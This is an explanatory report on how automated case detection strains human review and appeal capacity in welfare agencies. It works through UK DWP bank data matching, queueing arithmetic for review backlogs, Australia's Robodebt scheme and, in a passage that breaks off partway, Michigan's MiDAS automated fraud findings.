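# Human review and appeal capacity when automation multiplies cases

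## How mass decisions are reviewed, and when a review queue fails

Public agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as whether a family qualifies for a benefit, how much tax a worker owes, or whether a visa applicant may enter the country. Computers now do much of the work of finding cases, and sometimes of deciding them. Agencies usually defend this by pointing to the people who can check the result, including caseworkers, phone staff, officials who reconsider decisions on request, and tribunals.

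Human review means that a person with the power to change the result looks at an individual case, at any stage. An internal review is a second look by the agency that made the decision, usually requested by the person affected. An appeal goes to a body outside the agency, such as a tribunal or court. All of these take time from a limited number of trained people. If automation raises the number of cases faster than the agency can add reviewers, cases wait longer, reviewers spend less time on each one, or some people get no review. In welfare and immigration, a wrong decision can leave someone without an income or the right to stay in the country.

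### One benefit decision, stage by stage

A current British scheme illustrates the first stages. Under the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most UK benefits, can require banks to search their customers' accounts for signs that a benefit payment is wrong. The power covers Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit), Pension Credit, and Employment and Support Allowance. DWP wants this power because it estimates that it overpaid £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024 to 2025, and because a claimant whose overpayment goes unnoticed ends up with a large debt.

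DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) describes the first step, a data match. The department sends a bank a notice containing "eligibility indicators", such as savings above £16,000, the limit for Universal Credit. The bank searches the accounts that receive the benefit, along with the same holder's linked accounts, and returns names, dates of birth, account details and how the accounts met the indicator. The law forbids DWP from asking for transaction information. A claimant might have £16,400 in the bank, including a recent £3,000 back-payment of benefit that the rules tell DWP to ignore for a year. The bank's search would find the total but not where the money came from. Nobody has yet made a decision about her in particular, but officials roughly determined how many people like her would be caught when they chose the indicator.

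Her details then reach DWP as a flag. Some flags concern the wrong person because the account belongs to an appointee, someone who handles benefit money on another's behalf, and DWP staff have to discover that. In other schemes the flag comes from a statistical score. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) described a model, trained on past claims, that scored new ones. DWP paused payment on those with high scores until a member of staff had looked at them. DWP is now testing an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), and again says that staff will make all the decisions.

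The first human review is the check before a decision. A caseworker can ask the claimant about her savings, learn about the back-payment and close the case with little harm done. DWP undertakes in its Code that no decision about entitlement will follow automatically from the bank data alone, and it promised in a factsheet that a human would always be involved in any decision that may affect an award. While the Bill was still before Parliament, the campaign groups Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE (2025) objected that its text did not make this promise explicit. Their objection has some force, because a code is easier to change than an Act, even though DWP must consult the public and go back to Parliament before it changes the Code in substance. "Involved" is also a loose word, since it could describe a caseworker who spends an hour on the file or one who clicks through it in thirty seconds.

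If a caseworker makes a mistake, the notice sent to the claimant starts the time limits for a challenge and may be the first she hears of the matter, but it does not correct the mistake. Where DWP suspects fraud, her payments may stop before the notice goes out. The government's guidance page *Benefit fraud* warns that benefits may stop during an investigation and that claimants will get a letter if this happens.

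Many people respond to a decision letter by phoning or visiting an office. The staff member they reach can usually explain the letter, record new evidence and pass the file on, but can rarely reverse the decision. Much of this contact therefore takes staff time without being human review in the strict sense.

To get the decision changed, the claimant has to ask for an internal review, which DWP calls mandatory reconsideration. Another official looks at the case and can replace the decision. If that fails, the claimant can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of DWP and can also replace the decision. The consumer organisation Which? confirms in *Can the DWP check your bank account* that people DWP has wrongly flagged can challenge the result. They use these same routes, because the Code's chapters on review and appeal are for banks that object to a notice.

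The last stage is collection. The Child Poverty Action Group notes that the 2025 Act lets DWP take overpayments directly from a person's bank account, and ask a court to disqualify someone from driving over an outstanding overpayment of at least £1,000. Debt staff can usually agree to slower repayment, but they cannot decide that the debt never existed. A claimant who first learns of the error at this stage has to go back to internal review, perhaps after the deadline.

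The caseworker can stop a decision before it is issued, and the official who reconsiders it or the tribunal can reverse it afterwards. The caseworker's workload depends on the number of flags. The other two see only the cases that claimants contest, so their workload depends on the number of decisions multiplied by the contest rate, the share of decisions that claimants challenge. An agency that issues 3,000 adverse decisions a week with a contest rate of 4% sends 120 cases a week to internal review. If it issues 9,000 at the same contest rate, it sends 360.

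### How manual work held the volume down

Before automated matching, an officer opening a case had to pull the file, compare the records and write to the claimant. This work kept the number of new cases from getting very far ahead of the number staff could finish, so the agency did not have to set a limit.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the same mechanism in patent offices and academic publishing. The effort of drafting an application or a paper used to limit how many arrived, so institutions could process everything promptly without ever adopting that as a principle. Generative AI removes that limit. Data matching has a similar effect inside an agency, because a query takes about as much effort to write whether it returns 500 names or 500,000. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, data matching removed the limit on welfare debt reviews.

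Review systems built in the manual period therefore have little record at high volume. Their short waits and careful files come from a small caseload, and are little evidence of how the same office would cope with ten times as many cases. DWP seems aware of this. It is starting with a small number of banks, and one stated purpose of this "Test and Learn" period is to make sure it has enough staff to act on the data before a wider rollout. The pilot is therefore partly a way to estimate review work. In a written answer of 9 November, *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), the department said it was still in that phase.

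Naito's account needs adjusting before it applies to benefits. He expects overload to persist where anyone can submit a case, and he excludes fields in which the institution controls its own caseload. A benefits agency is in both positions. It controls how many flags it generates and can slow the data match if caseworkers fall behind, but it does not control how many people phone or appeal afterwards. The agency can therefore stop overload at the first check, but by the time anyone at the tribunal notices overload there, the agency has already caused it.

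### Volume, handling time and reviewer time

Naito states the basic condition as an inequality. Let V be the number of cases that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one case needs at the proper depth, and C the reviewer time available in that period. Review can be substantive only if

V × L ≤ C.

L is the handling time. Naito divides it into identifying the type of claim, judging it, and acting on the judgment, which in a benefits office means writing reasons and correcting the award. Better software may shorten the judging, but it does much less to shorten the last step, because someone still has to produce a response for every case that needs one.

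If the easy cases go first, cutting V reduces the work by a smaller proportion. *HMRC customer service* (2024), by the UK's National Audit Office, describes an example at the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC). Advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022-23 than in 2019-20, but the average call took 13 minutes 48 seconds, up from 11 minutes 24 seconds, so total handling time fell by only 6%. The auditors attribute part of the increase to simple queries moving online, which left phone staff with harder ones, and part to more complicated tax affairs. They could not rule out that advisers had become less efficient. In the first eleven months of 2023-24, the average call took 15 minutes 4 seconds.

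When V × L exceeds C, some cases go without review or all of them get less. Either way, reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors, and the agency will have trouble noticing. Suppose 5% of 100 daily cases contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of these, so they find four and miss one. Now suppose volume triples with the same staff, and the catch rate falls to 40% because each file gets a third of the time. Reviewers then find six errors and miss nine, but the agency sees only that the number found has risen from four to six.

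Naito calls his constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. The multiplication is correct, but L has no value until someone defines "the proper depth", and an agency under pressure can satisfy the inequality on paper by planning with a smaller L. His best support comes from patent offices, where examiners who get fewer hours per application after a promotion search less, grant more, and grant patents that hold up less well.

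He also calculates that if the load grows 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. Compounding growth describes appeals and complaints, which anyone can send, better than it describes data matching. A new match usually raises the load once, in the month it goes live, and extra staff are then either enough to handle it or not.

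### Waiting times below full capacity

Utilisation is incoming work divided by review capacity. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, write it out for a system that decides the clear cases itself and passes the doubtful ones to people:

ρ = (λ × r) / (k × μ).

Here λ (lambda) is the number of decisions arriving per day, r the share that goes to a person, k the number of reviewers, and μ (mu) the number of cases one reviewer can finish in a day. If 1,000 decisions arrive each day and a tenth go to twenty reviewers who can each finish six, then ρ (rho), the share of review capacity in use, is 100/120, or 83%. Doubling r has the same effect as doubling the volume, so a cautious setting that sends more cases to people can overload them just as a bigger programme can.

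At a utilisation of 1 or more the backlog, meaning the cases that have arrived and still await a decision, grows without limit. Trouble starts well before that. Cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, and an office needs slack to absorb the busy spells. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a classical result for the average wait when one reviewer takes cases that arrive at random:

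average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × variability factor × handling time.

The variability factor is 1 if handling times follow the exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are very long. The average wait is then ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average handling time. That multiple is 0.8/0.2 = 4 at 80% utilisation, 0.95/0.05 = 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%. If a case takes an hour on average, a new case waits on average half a working day at 80% and more than twelve working days at 99%. Going from 95% to 99% adds about 4% more work but makes the wait about five times as long.

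Real agencies have more than one reviewer, and a team that shares one queue does much better, since a new case waits only if everybody is busy. The Danish engineer Agner Erlang devised the standard formula for telephone exchanges. For a team of twenty, on the same assumptions, it gives the following.

| Utilisation | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, twenty reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
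| 80% | 4 handling times | 0.06 handling times |
| 90% | 9 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.7 |
| 100% or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

A large team can therefore run at 90% of capacity with almost no delay and still have very little room for more work. Because delays are short, its managers may reasonably overestimate that room. The wait at 99% is about seventeen times the wait at 90%, and the queue collapses at the same utilization whether the team has twenty people or one. Bartolucci and Vivo take capacity to mean that of the scarcest layer of staff, often the senior reviewers or specialist adjudicators, so the queue in an office of two hundred may depend on six people.

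### Twenty reviewers and 300 cases a day

If twenty reviewers each handle six cases in an eight-hour day, at 80 minutes per case, the office can finish 120 cases a day. When 100 arrive each day, reviewers are busy 83% of the time and, by Erlang's formula, a new case waits an average of about eight minutes for a reviewer.

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) states that in a steady system, the average number of items present equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time an item spends there. One of its examples is a student who receives 50 messages a day that need an answer and has 150 unanswered on average, so she takes an average of three days to reply. The law holds regardless of how many servers there are or the order in which they take the work, and a manager can calculate any of the three quantities from the other two. In the review office, a case spends 88 minutes,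 eight waiting and 80 with a reviewer. That is 0.18 of a working day, so at 100 arrivals a day about 18 cases are open on average.

Now the agency connects a data match, and arrivals rise to 300 a day, which takes utilisation to 2.5. The agency completes 120 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 180 a day and reaches 10,800 after 60 working days, or about three months. A case that joins the back of the queue then waits 10,800/120, or 90 working days, more than four months.

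Little's law must be applied carefully here because it assumes a steady state, and this office is far from one. Dividing the backlog by arrivals gives 10,800/300, or 36 days. That is how long the case reviewers finish on day 60 has waited, since it arrived on day 24. An agency that reports the waiting time of the cases it has just closed would truthfully publish 36 days, while a person applying that day faces a 90-day wait.

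Clearing the backlog takes longer than building it did. If the agency switches off the match on day 60 and arrivals return to 100 a day, the office can clear only 20 backlogged cases a day. It would need 540 working days, more than two years, to recover from three months of overload. Doubling the staff would cut that to 77 days, if the agency could find twenty trained reviewers immediately. Keeping up with 300 cases a day would have taken fifty reviewers working with no slack, or sixty to return to the 83% utilization at which the office started.

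### Repeat contacts

People who are kept waiting make repeat contacts, which are further calls, visits or filings about a case that earlier contact did not settle. These add work for an organisation that is already behind.

HMRC classed 72% of its calls in 2023-24 as "failure demand", up from 65% in 2018-19. This means calls made because something had not been done, or not been done right, for the customer. The National Audit Office explains that the category includes calls caused by HMRC's delays and mistakes, but also calls from people who want reassurance or who face a penalty after their own error, so better service would not remove all of it. At least 13% of all calls came from people chasing progress, which is a firmer figure. HMRC did not know how much staff time any of these calls took.

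In the simplest model, unsettled cases come back for a full review. If a share q of finished cases returns each time, the total arrival rate is the original rate divided by (1 − q). At 100 new cases a day and a return rate of 20%, reviewers face 125 cases a day but can finish only 120. Above a return rate of one in six, the office is permanently overloaded, even with no additional claimants.

Progress-chasing works differently, because it grows with the backlog. In the earlier example of an office receiving 300 cases a day, suppose each person waiting rings once every 20 working days and each call takes a reviewer ten minutes. A backlog of 10,800 would then produce 540 calls a day, which would use up 90 of the reviewers' 160 hours and leave time for about 52 cases instead of 120. By the 17th working day the backlog passes 3,200, and the calls take up all the spare capacity the office had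 when it received 100 cases a day. From then on, the backlog would keep growing even if new cases immediately fell back to that level. If they stay at 300 a day, the backlog reaches roughly 13,100 by day 60 instead of 10,800, and after about 82 days calls take up all the reviewers' time.

No agency would let matters go that far. It might move the calls to a separate phone team, which protects the reviewers but means paying for staff who cannot decide cases. Or it might leave calls unanswered, which takes none of its advisers' time but leaves the callers' problems unresolved. The National Audit Office's *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service* estimates that HMRC answered 16 million of 36.5 million attempted calls in 2023-24.

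### What the simple models leave out

The formulas assume that cases arrive one by one, at random, but a bank search delivers many cases in one file. Suppose the 100 cases a day arrive instead as a batch of 2,000 on the first working day of each month. Utilisation is still 83%, and the office still clears each batch before the next arrives, but the average wait rises from eight minutes to more than eight working days.

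Case lengths can also vary more or less than the exponential pattern implies, and automation can lengthen queues by making them more uneven, even when it shortens the average case. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual work that takes an hour per task with an AI-assisted route in which a reviewer checks a draft for half an hour. In 15% of tasks, the reviewer misses an error that later needs a long repair. The assisted route averages 51 minutes per task, but at moderate load it produces longer queues because the rare repairs hold up everything behind them. Above about 76% of manual capacity, the saving in average time outweighs the irregularity, and the assisted route produces shorter queues. So automation can relieve an overloaded review office, but only if checking time plus expected repair time is less than the time the work takes by hand, which is a demanding condition. The comparison is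 a calculation based on chosen numbers, not field data. An agency could test it by logging how long staff spend on each case, including later corrections.

Reviewers' accuracy and availability also vary. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their model holds the human error rate constant, although long shifts of deferred cases tire people and raise it. At HMRC, staff took an average of 11 days of sick leave in 2023-24, a third more than in 2019-20, and about 9% of calls went to the wrong team first. Sick leave and misdirected calls both reduce the capacity expected from a given headcount. Capacity calculations also assume that reviewers spend the proper time on each file, but the easiest way for an office to clear a backlog is to shorten that time.

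Queueing models of this kind assume that everyone stays until served, but some claimants miss deadlines, run out of phone credit or decide that the money is not worth the fight. If 180 of the 300 people arriving each day dropped out before anyone opened their file, the twenty reviewers would finish the other 120 and the backlog would stop growing, but three in five people would have had no review.

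## Robodebt: debt reviews rise from 20,000 a year to a planned 783,000

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to find and recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through Centrelink, had previously investigated about 20,000 suspect records a year. For the financial year 2016–17 it planned about 783,000 checks, 39 times as many, and expected most of the people checked to use a website and never speak to an officer.

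The most detailed account of the workload is *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies. Glenn reviewed DHS's pilot report, its staff instructions and individual complaints. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later examined how the scheme came about and why it lasted. In its overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal".

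### What officers did before the scheme

Since 2004, DHS had compared the income benefit recipients declared with the pay their employers reported to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). This turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. DHS ranked them by risk, investigated the top 20,000 or so, and left the rest because it could not afford the staff. Staff time also limited the number of cases in other offices before automatic matching.

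Compliance officers treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. An officer first looked for an innocent explanation, such as a recipient who had declared her job under "Maccas" while the employer used its company name. If an overpayment still seemed likely, the officer sent the person a legal notice requiring payslips. If the person did not provide them, the officer used statutory powers to get payroll records from the employer. Between 17% and 25.5% of the people DHS contacted from 2007 to 2010 turned out to have no debt.

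The payroll records mattered because Australian benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight, while the ATO figure usually covers a whole year. The officer entered the fortnightly amounts into a calculator and raised a debt if it showed an overpayment. DHS guidelines allowed officers to spread an annual figure evenly over the period only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted".

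### Who inherited the work

DHS changed this process in two steps. In July 2015 it began an interim stage in which officers still handled each case but no longer contacted employers. In July 2016 it launched the website, which it called the Online Compliance Intervention.

| Task | Until June 2015 | Interim stage, from July 2015 | Website, from July 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Officer contacts the person | Letter with a helpline number | Automatic letter, without a phone number until January 2017 |
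| Finding out fortnightly pay | Officer, from payslips or the employer | The person | The person |
| Entering the figures | Officer | Officer | The person |
| Calculating the debt | Officer | Officer | The system, with some cases passed to officers |
| If fortnightly figures are missing | Officer averages annual income after trying everything else | Officer averages annual income | The system averages annual income |

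The employer enquiry was probably the slowest step, and DHS dropped it a year before the website existed. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, dates the change to November 2016, but Glenn's earlier date fits the interim stage. Software then took over the letters and the arithmetic, and recipients had to establish the facts, with no power to demand anything from an employer. In V × L ≤ C, DHS had cut L, its own handling time per case, by shifting much of that time to recipients, whose hours it did not count.

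Recipients had 21 days to reply, although they could ask for more time, and the questions went back as far as 2010–11. DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. A witness quoted in Parliament of Australia's *Communicating with Centrelink*, who had worked in the public sector for many years, went through the questions online with her daughter and found some of them nonsensical. She said the website would not let users move on without an answer, so people guessed.

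Glenn describes Ms H, who received a debt notice for $5,874.53. ATO data showed her working for one business throughout 2010–11, but she had left in November 2010 and claimed benefit after that. She could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times. Officers told her that contacting the employer was her responsibility, and at one point sent her back to the website to resubmit bank statements she had already provided. DHS had phoned or written to the same business in December 2010, confirmed her leaving date and put it on her file. An officer later reassessed the case by hand and reduced the debt to zero.

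### Income averaging, with an example

Ms H's debt came from income averaging, which divides the pay from a period of employment evenly over its fortnights. The website averaged the income of people who did not reply or who accepted the ATO's annual total. It also used averaging to fill the gaps when people entered only some of their pay.

Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight before the payment is reduced, and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above that. A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no earnings while on the benefit, so she does not owe any money back.

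Her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The system averages this over 26 fortnights and assumes she earned $500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. That is $400 above the limit, which reduces her entitlement by $200 a fortnight and produces a debt of 13 × $200 = $2,600. If she does not reply, the website automatically adds a 10% "recovery fee", bringing the debt to $2,860.

If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the system would have averaged her pay over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt. But employers could report the whole financial year instead. Averaging can also understate a debt. Someone who drew the benefit all year and hid the same earnings would have been overpaid by 13 × $450 = $5,850, but averaging would give a debt of 26 × $200 = $5,200.

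DHS had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department (2023), which summarised the Royal Commission's report for other agencies, a 2014 DHS analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount officers calculated manually. That figure counts a difference of a few dollars the same as one of thousands, so it is a poor measure of the harm. DHS could have measured it, but told Glenn that it had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low.

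### The 2015 pilot

The pilot had two phases. In the first, DHS sent letters to 1,000 people with suspected debts for 2010–11. Staff at one site calculated the debt before the person rang, while staff at the other did so during the call. In the second phase, contact-centre staff handled the cases of 1,600 people from several risk categories over three financial years and passed the harder calculations to a processing team.

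DHS reported that 69.6% of the cases ended in a debt, averaging $2,546. Only 40% of people got in touch after the first letter, and half of those agreed to go ahead on the ATO's figures. Ten per cent made contact to discuss the outcome. Forty-five people lodged what DHS called appeals, a rate of about 2%, which the department noted was below normal. DHS review officers decided these, so they were internal reviews, not tribunal appeals.

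Nine of the 45 people withdrew after an explanation. By the time DHS wrote up the pilot, its officers had decided eight of the other cases and changed the result in seven, reducing or otherwise varying five debts and setting two aside. Most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations, but in two cases DHS already held the information that altered the result. Eight decisions are too few to estimate an overturn rate, and the first cases decided may have been the easiest to correct. Even so, the results were a reason to wait for the remaining decisions before treating a low contest rate as good news.

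The pilot's contact rate was a clearer warning, because if 60% of people did not respond to a letter, averaging would decide most cases. It did. DHS figures for 27 January 2017, cited by the Royal Commission, show that 76% of the people who had been through the website had averaged debts, 99,404 in all. DHS could also have used the pilot results to forecast how many people would need help from its staff.

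A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the start of the pilot to April. These dates do not support Glenn's statement that DHS ran the pilot before it sought government approval. DHS finished its report on the pilot on 25 August, eight weeks after it began the much larger interim stage.

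### From 1,000 online cases to 20,000 letters a week

During the interim stage, officers worked through 100,000 discrepancies, five times the previous annual number. The website opened in July 2016 with a limited release of about 1,000 cases. DHS had planned the full release for the same month but delayed it until September. It then sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of discrepancies it had previously investigated in a year.

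At that pace it would have taken 39 weeks to reach 783,000. DHS never reached that number with the original website, because it paused the scheme in January 2017 to make repairs. In calendar year 2016 it sent debt notices to 126,571 people through the website.

In a footnote, Glenn gives two reasons why the 100,000 interim cases were not a thorough test of the website. Everyone who responded during the interim stage spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen, use judgment, tell the person what to do and enter the figures. On the website, recipients had to work out what to do and enter the figures themselves. DHS had also taken the riskiest discrepancies first, so the cases left for the website probably included more people who owed nothing. The Royal Commission made the related point that the 20,000 files officers had already examined for each past year had probably yielded most of the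 recoverable money.

The interim stage measured how well officers handled the cases most likely to be debts, but DHS then removed the officers and changed which cases were reviewed. Only the limited release tested the website, and its thousand cases were too few to noticeably affect the queues of a national phone service. They were enough to show whether people understood the screens, but DHS had put off user testing until 2017. The Commission found that DHS went ahead with the full release while several known problems remained unsolved. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared years earlier, or counted the same job twice under two employer names. Officers also struggled with the system.

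### Letters without a phone number

The first letter from the website gave no phone number. According to the Commission, DHS staff had taken advice on "behavioural insights" and left it out deliberately, so that people would have to respond online. The compliance team had a helpline, but its number appeared in the website's help section, which people who could not log in could not see, and on the debt notice, which arrived after the system had made its decision. People who could not log in therefore got the number too late to make a call that might have prevented a wrong debt.

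Many people rang Centrelink's general lines or went to an office. Waits on the general lines were longer than on the helpline, and the staff who answered had little training in the new system. DHS had told them to send callers to the website first and to pass those having difficulty to the helpline. Glenn found that staff often missed the second instruction. Many records carried a standing note to refer the person to their online account. One man, Mr R, who said he did not know how to use the website, was told that if he came to an office he would have to use a computer there without help.

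Mr J received a debt of $92.28. He rang on 5 December 2016 and waited a long time on hold before a staff member told him that the calculation seemed to be wrong and he didn't need to do anything. The call lasted over 47 minutes. He rang the compliance helpline later that day to check, and after 20 minutes still had no clear answer. Two days later, DHS sent him a letter demanding payment. He rang again, and after 30 minutes the staff member suggested that he visit an office for his login details. He did, but the website kept crashing. DHS cancelled the debt when he gave his earnings verbally, which he could have done in the first call. It refused his request for compensation, but conceded that its officers' inability to explain the debt showed "a knowledge gap".

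Those three calls lasted 97 minutes, some of it on hold. Even if staff spent only half of that with him, that was a lot of staff time for a $92.28 debt that did not exist. His experience was not unusual among the complainants. Ms M had at least eight contacts with Centrelink in three months over a debt of $533.33, and was still waiting for an internal review in February 2017. DHS caused most of these repeat contacts by answering the earlier ones badly.

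The consequences for some people were much worse than lost time. Ms C's debt was first assessed at $4,386.09, and under pressure from a collection agency she agreed to pay $500 at once and $80 a week. She wrote to the minister that she had missed shifts because she spent hours on the phone to Centrelink, had lost her job through stress and was having suicidal thoughts. An officer later reassessed the debt at $507.55, only slightly more than the first payment. Newspapers published many such accounts in December 2016 and January 2017, including one of a young man's suicide.

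On 6 January 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office asked the Department of Human Services to put a phone number on its letters to people about possible debts. The department added the number in bold on the first page on 20 January, then moved it to the back page in a new version of the letter in February.

### Busy signals and extra staff

Callers to Centrelink got a busy signal 29 million times in 2015–16 and 55 million times in 2016–17. Apps that redial automatically made about a fifth of these calls. The figures count attempts, not people, so someone who gets nineteen busy signals before getting through is counted nineteen times.

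Robodebt cannot account for the whole rise in busy signals. The additional 26 million equal 33 for each of the 783,000 checks DHS had planned for the year, and it carried out far fewer checks than that in the months before the pause. Only about 8% of the debt notices DHS sent in 2016 came from the website, although press coverage led many people with other debts to think theirs were among them, and some of them presumably rang too. The Ombudsman's office had already criticised the poor record of the general lines in 2014 and 2015. In its 2015 report, it also warned that moving services online often brings in more calls, from people who cannot log in or want to know what has happened to their claim.

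DHS recruited staff for the launch and moved others across, but Glenn judged that it put too few of them on the phones. The Royal Commission called the online component "an abject failure", and found that DHS had to bring in large numbers of people on short-term contracts and through labour-hire firms to cope with enquiries. This cost was one reason why the scheme never produced its promised savings. The government had expected a package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme, and the estimate depended on keeping staff out of the process. Temporary staff were also a poor substitute for compliance officers, because new recruits need training before they can explain a debt, and callers who don't get an explanation ring back.

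Official complaint figures understated the problem. DHS told Glenn that complaints about the website came to less than 1% of the letters it had sent. He suspected that DHS was resolving many disputes as "reassessments", in which staff recalculated a debt on new information, without recording them as complaints. Approaches to his own office about Centrelink rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. A contest rate that leaves out reassessments, as the pilot's 2% apparently did, understates how many people challenge a debt and how much staff time their challenges take.

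### The Ombudsman's verdict and the later inquiries

Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the facts DHS held when it decided each case, and that the system could calculate a debt correctly if the person entered the right income. He also rejected the 20% "error rate" that critics were quoting. That figure was the share of people who explained a discrepancy and turned out to owe nothing, and it was about the same as under the manual process.

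The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 20% covers people whom DHS cleared. It doesn't show whether the remaining debts were the right size, or whether people who never replied owed anything. Glenn's footnote suggests that the website's cases should have included a larger share of people without debts. The share cleared may have stayed at 20% because averaging gave debts to many of those people when they did not respond. Accuracy on the facts DHS held also means little, because DHS had stopped collecting the information that would have settled what people owed. Glenn partly acknowledged this, writing that DHS could not say how many debts were too high without modelling, and advised it to check a large sample. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's later *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* described the main change more directly, as a shift in how DHS found facts and in the quality of information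 on which it was prepared to decide.

The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme was unlawful. The Social Security Act tied entitlement to actual fortnightly income, and an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefit policy, had raised this concern in 2014. Glenn's report did not question the legal basis of averaging, and for two years ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful.

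DSS first gave the Ombudsman a 2017 advice that supported averaging and withheld the one from 2014. When he pressed for the earlier advice, senior officials falsely told him that DHS had since changed its process. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell of DHS, for misleading DSS officers in 2015 while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and cleared the other four people it investigated.

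This undermines Glenn's report as evidence that averaging was lawful. It matters less for his findings on letters, calls and training. He took those largely from complaint files and DHS's own documents, and the Royal Commission broadly confirmed them. But DHS employees had substantial input into the report, so its approving remarks about the improvements of early 2017 deserve some caution.

### Would more reviewers have helped?

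If averaging was unlawful, review capacity may have had little to do with the failure, because more officers applying the same rule would only have produced unlawful debts sooner. The interim stage supports this view, since officers handled those 100,000 cases themselves and still averaged the income of people who did not reply. So does the record of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the independent body that heard benefit appeals. Several of its members set aside debts because an average alone could not prove them, but DHS decided whether to change the rule. It followed their directions in the individual cases and otherwise ignored the decisions, which the tribunal did not publish at that level.

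DHS adopted the averaging rule largely because it lacked the staff to do without it. An average was usable evidence when officers had other grounds for believing it, such as the person's confirmation that her pay had been regular. Officers rarely used averages under the old process because they could ask employers for the real figures. At the old ratio of staff to cases, doing the same for 783,000 people would have taken 39 times as many officers, which would have wiped out the savings. DHS could have kept the standard of proof and checked fewer people, but it lowered the standard instead. It described averaging as a "last resort" even though it had stopped making the enquiries that used to come first.

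Officers could correct errors caused by averaging when they had the time and permission to use the old working methods. In six of the complaints that Glenn describes, including those of Ms H and Ms C, staff reassessed the debts using payslips and other evidence, and the total fell from $20,597 to $1,717. People whose debts were right had less reason to complain, so these six cases are no guide to the average error.

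More officers of that kind would have prevented a large share of the wrong debts, but more officers told to average income would have prevented very few. Even a lawful scheme on this scale would have needed a well-staffed phone line, because recipients would still have had to account for pay from five years earlier.

In February 2017, DHS restored some of the human review it had removed by sending a case to an officer if the person disputed any part of the assessment or could not find payslips or bank statements. It also began sending first letters by registered post, extended the time to reply to 28 days from receipt, and promised to phone people who had not responded. These changes mostly helped the people DHS managed to reach. Until November 2019, it continued to average the income of those who did not answer. The government then ended the practice because its Solicitor-General had advised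 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. It later paid refunds and settled a class action.

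## MiDAS: Michigan's automated findings of unemployment fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA), which pays benefits to people who lose their jobs, launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency used it to raise debts, accuse people of fraud and add penalties of up to four times the alleged overpayment. Until August 2015, the software made fraud findings without staff involvement. The agency then switched off that function but kept the rest of the system.

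The fullest description of MiDAS comes from a lawsuit that five claimants brought against a software company, a consultancy and several officials. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained how the system worked. He was ruling on preliminary motions, before any trial had tested the evidence, but much of it came from the agency's own witnesses and documents.

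### From a mismatch to the claimant's wages

MiDAS compared the wages employers had paid with what claimants had told the agency. When the two disagreed, it flagged the claim and sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic contact got an email telling them to check their online account for the questionnaire and had 10 days to answer, while those who used paper had 14.

The form did not explain why the agency suspected fraud. It included a yes-or-no question about whether the person had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits, according to the plaintiffs' quotation of it in an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

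MiDAS usually made its findings at night, following "logic trees" the agency had given it. These were fixed sequences of rules that led from a claimant's answers to a decision. If the claimant missed the deadline to reply, the rules required a finding that she had knowingly misled the agency. If she replied, certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS was not programmed to establish.

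It then issued three documents. The first, a notice of determination, gave the agency's reasons for believing it had overpaid her, but not its reasons for thinking she had acted deliberately. In a second notice, with the same title and form number, the agency stated that she had misled it or concealed information, and it ended any benefit she was receiving. The third, a list of overpayments, was a demand for the money plus a penalty of two to four times the amount, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500. At the top rate, a claimant who had been overpaid $600 was billed $3,000.

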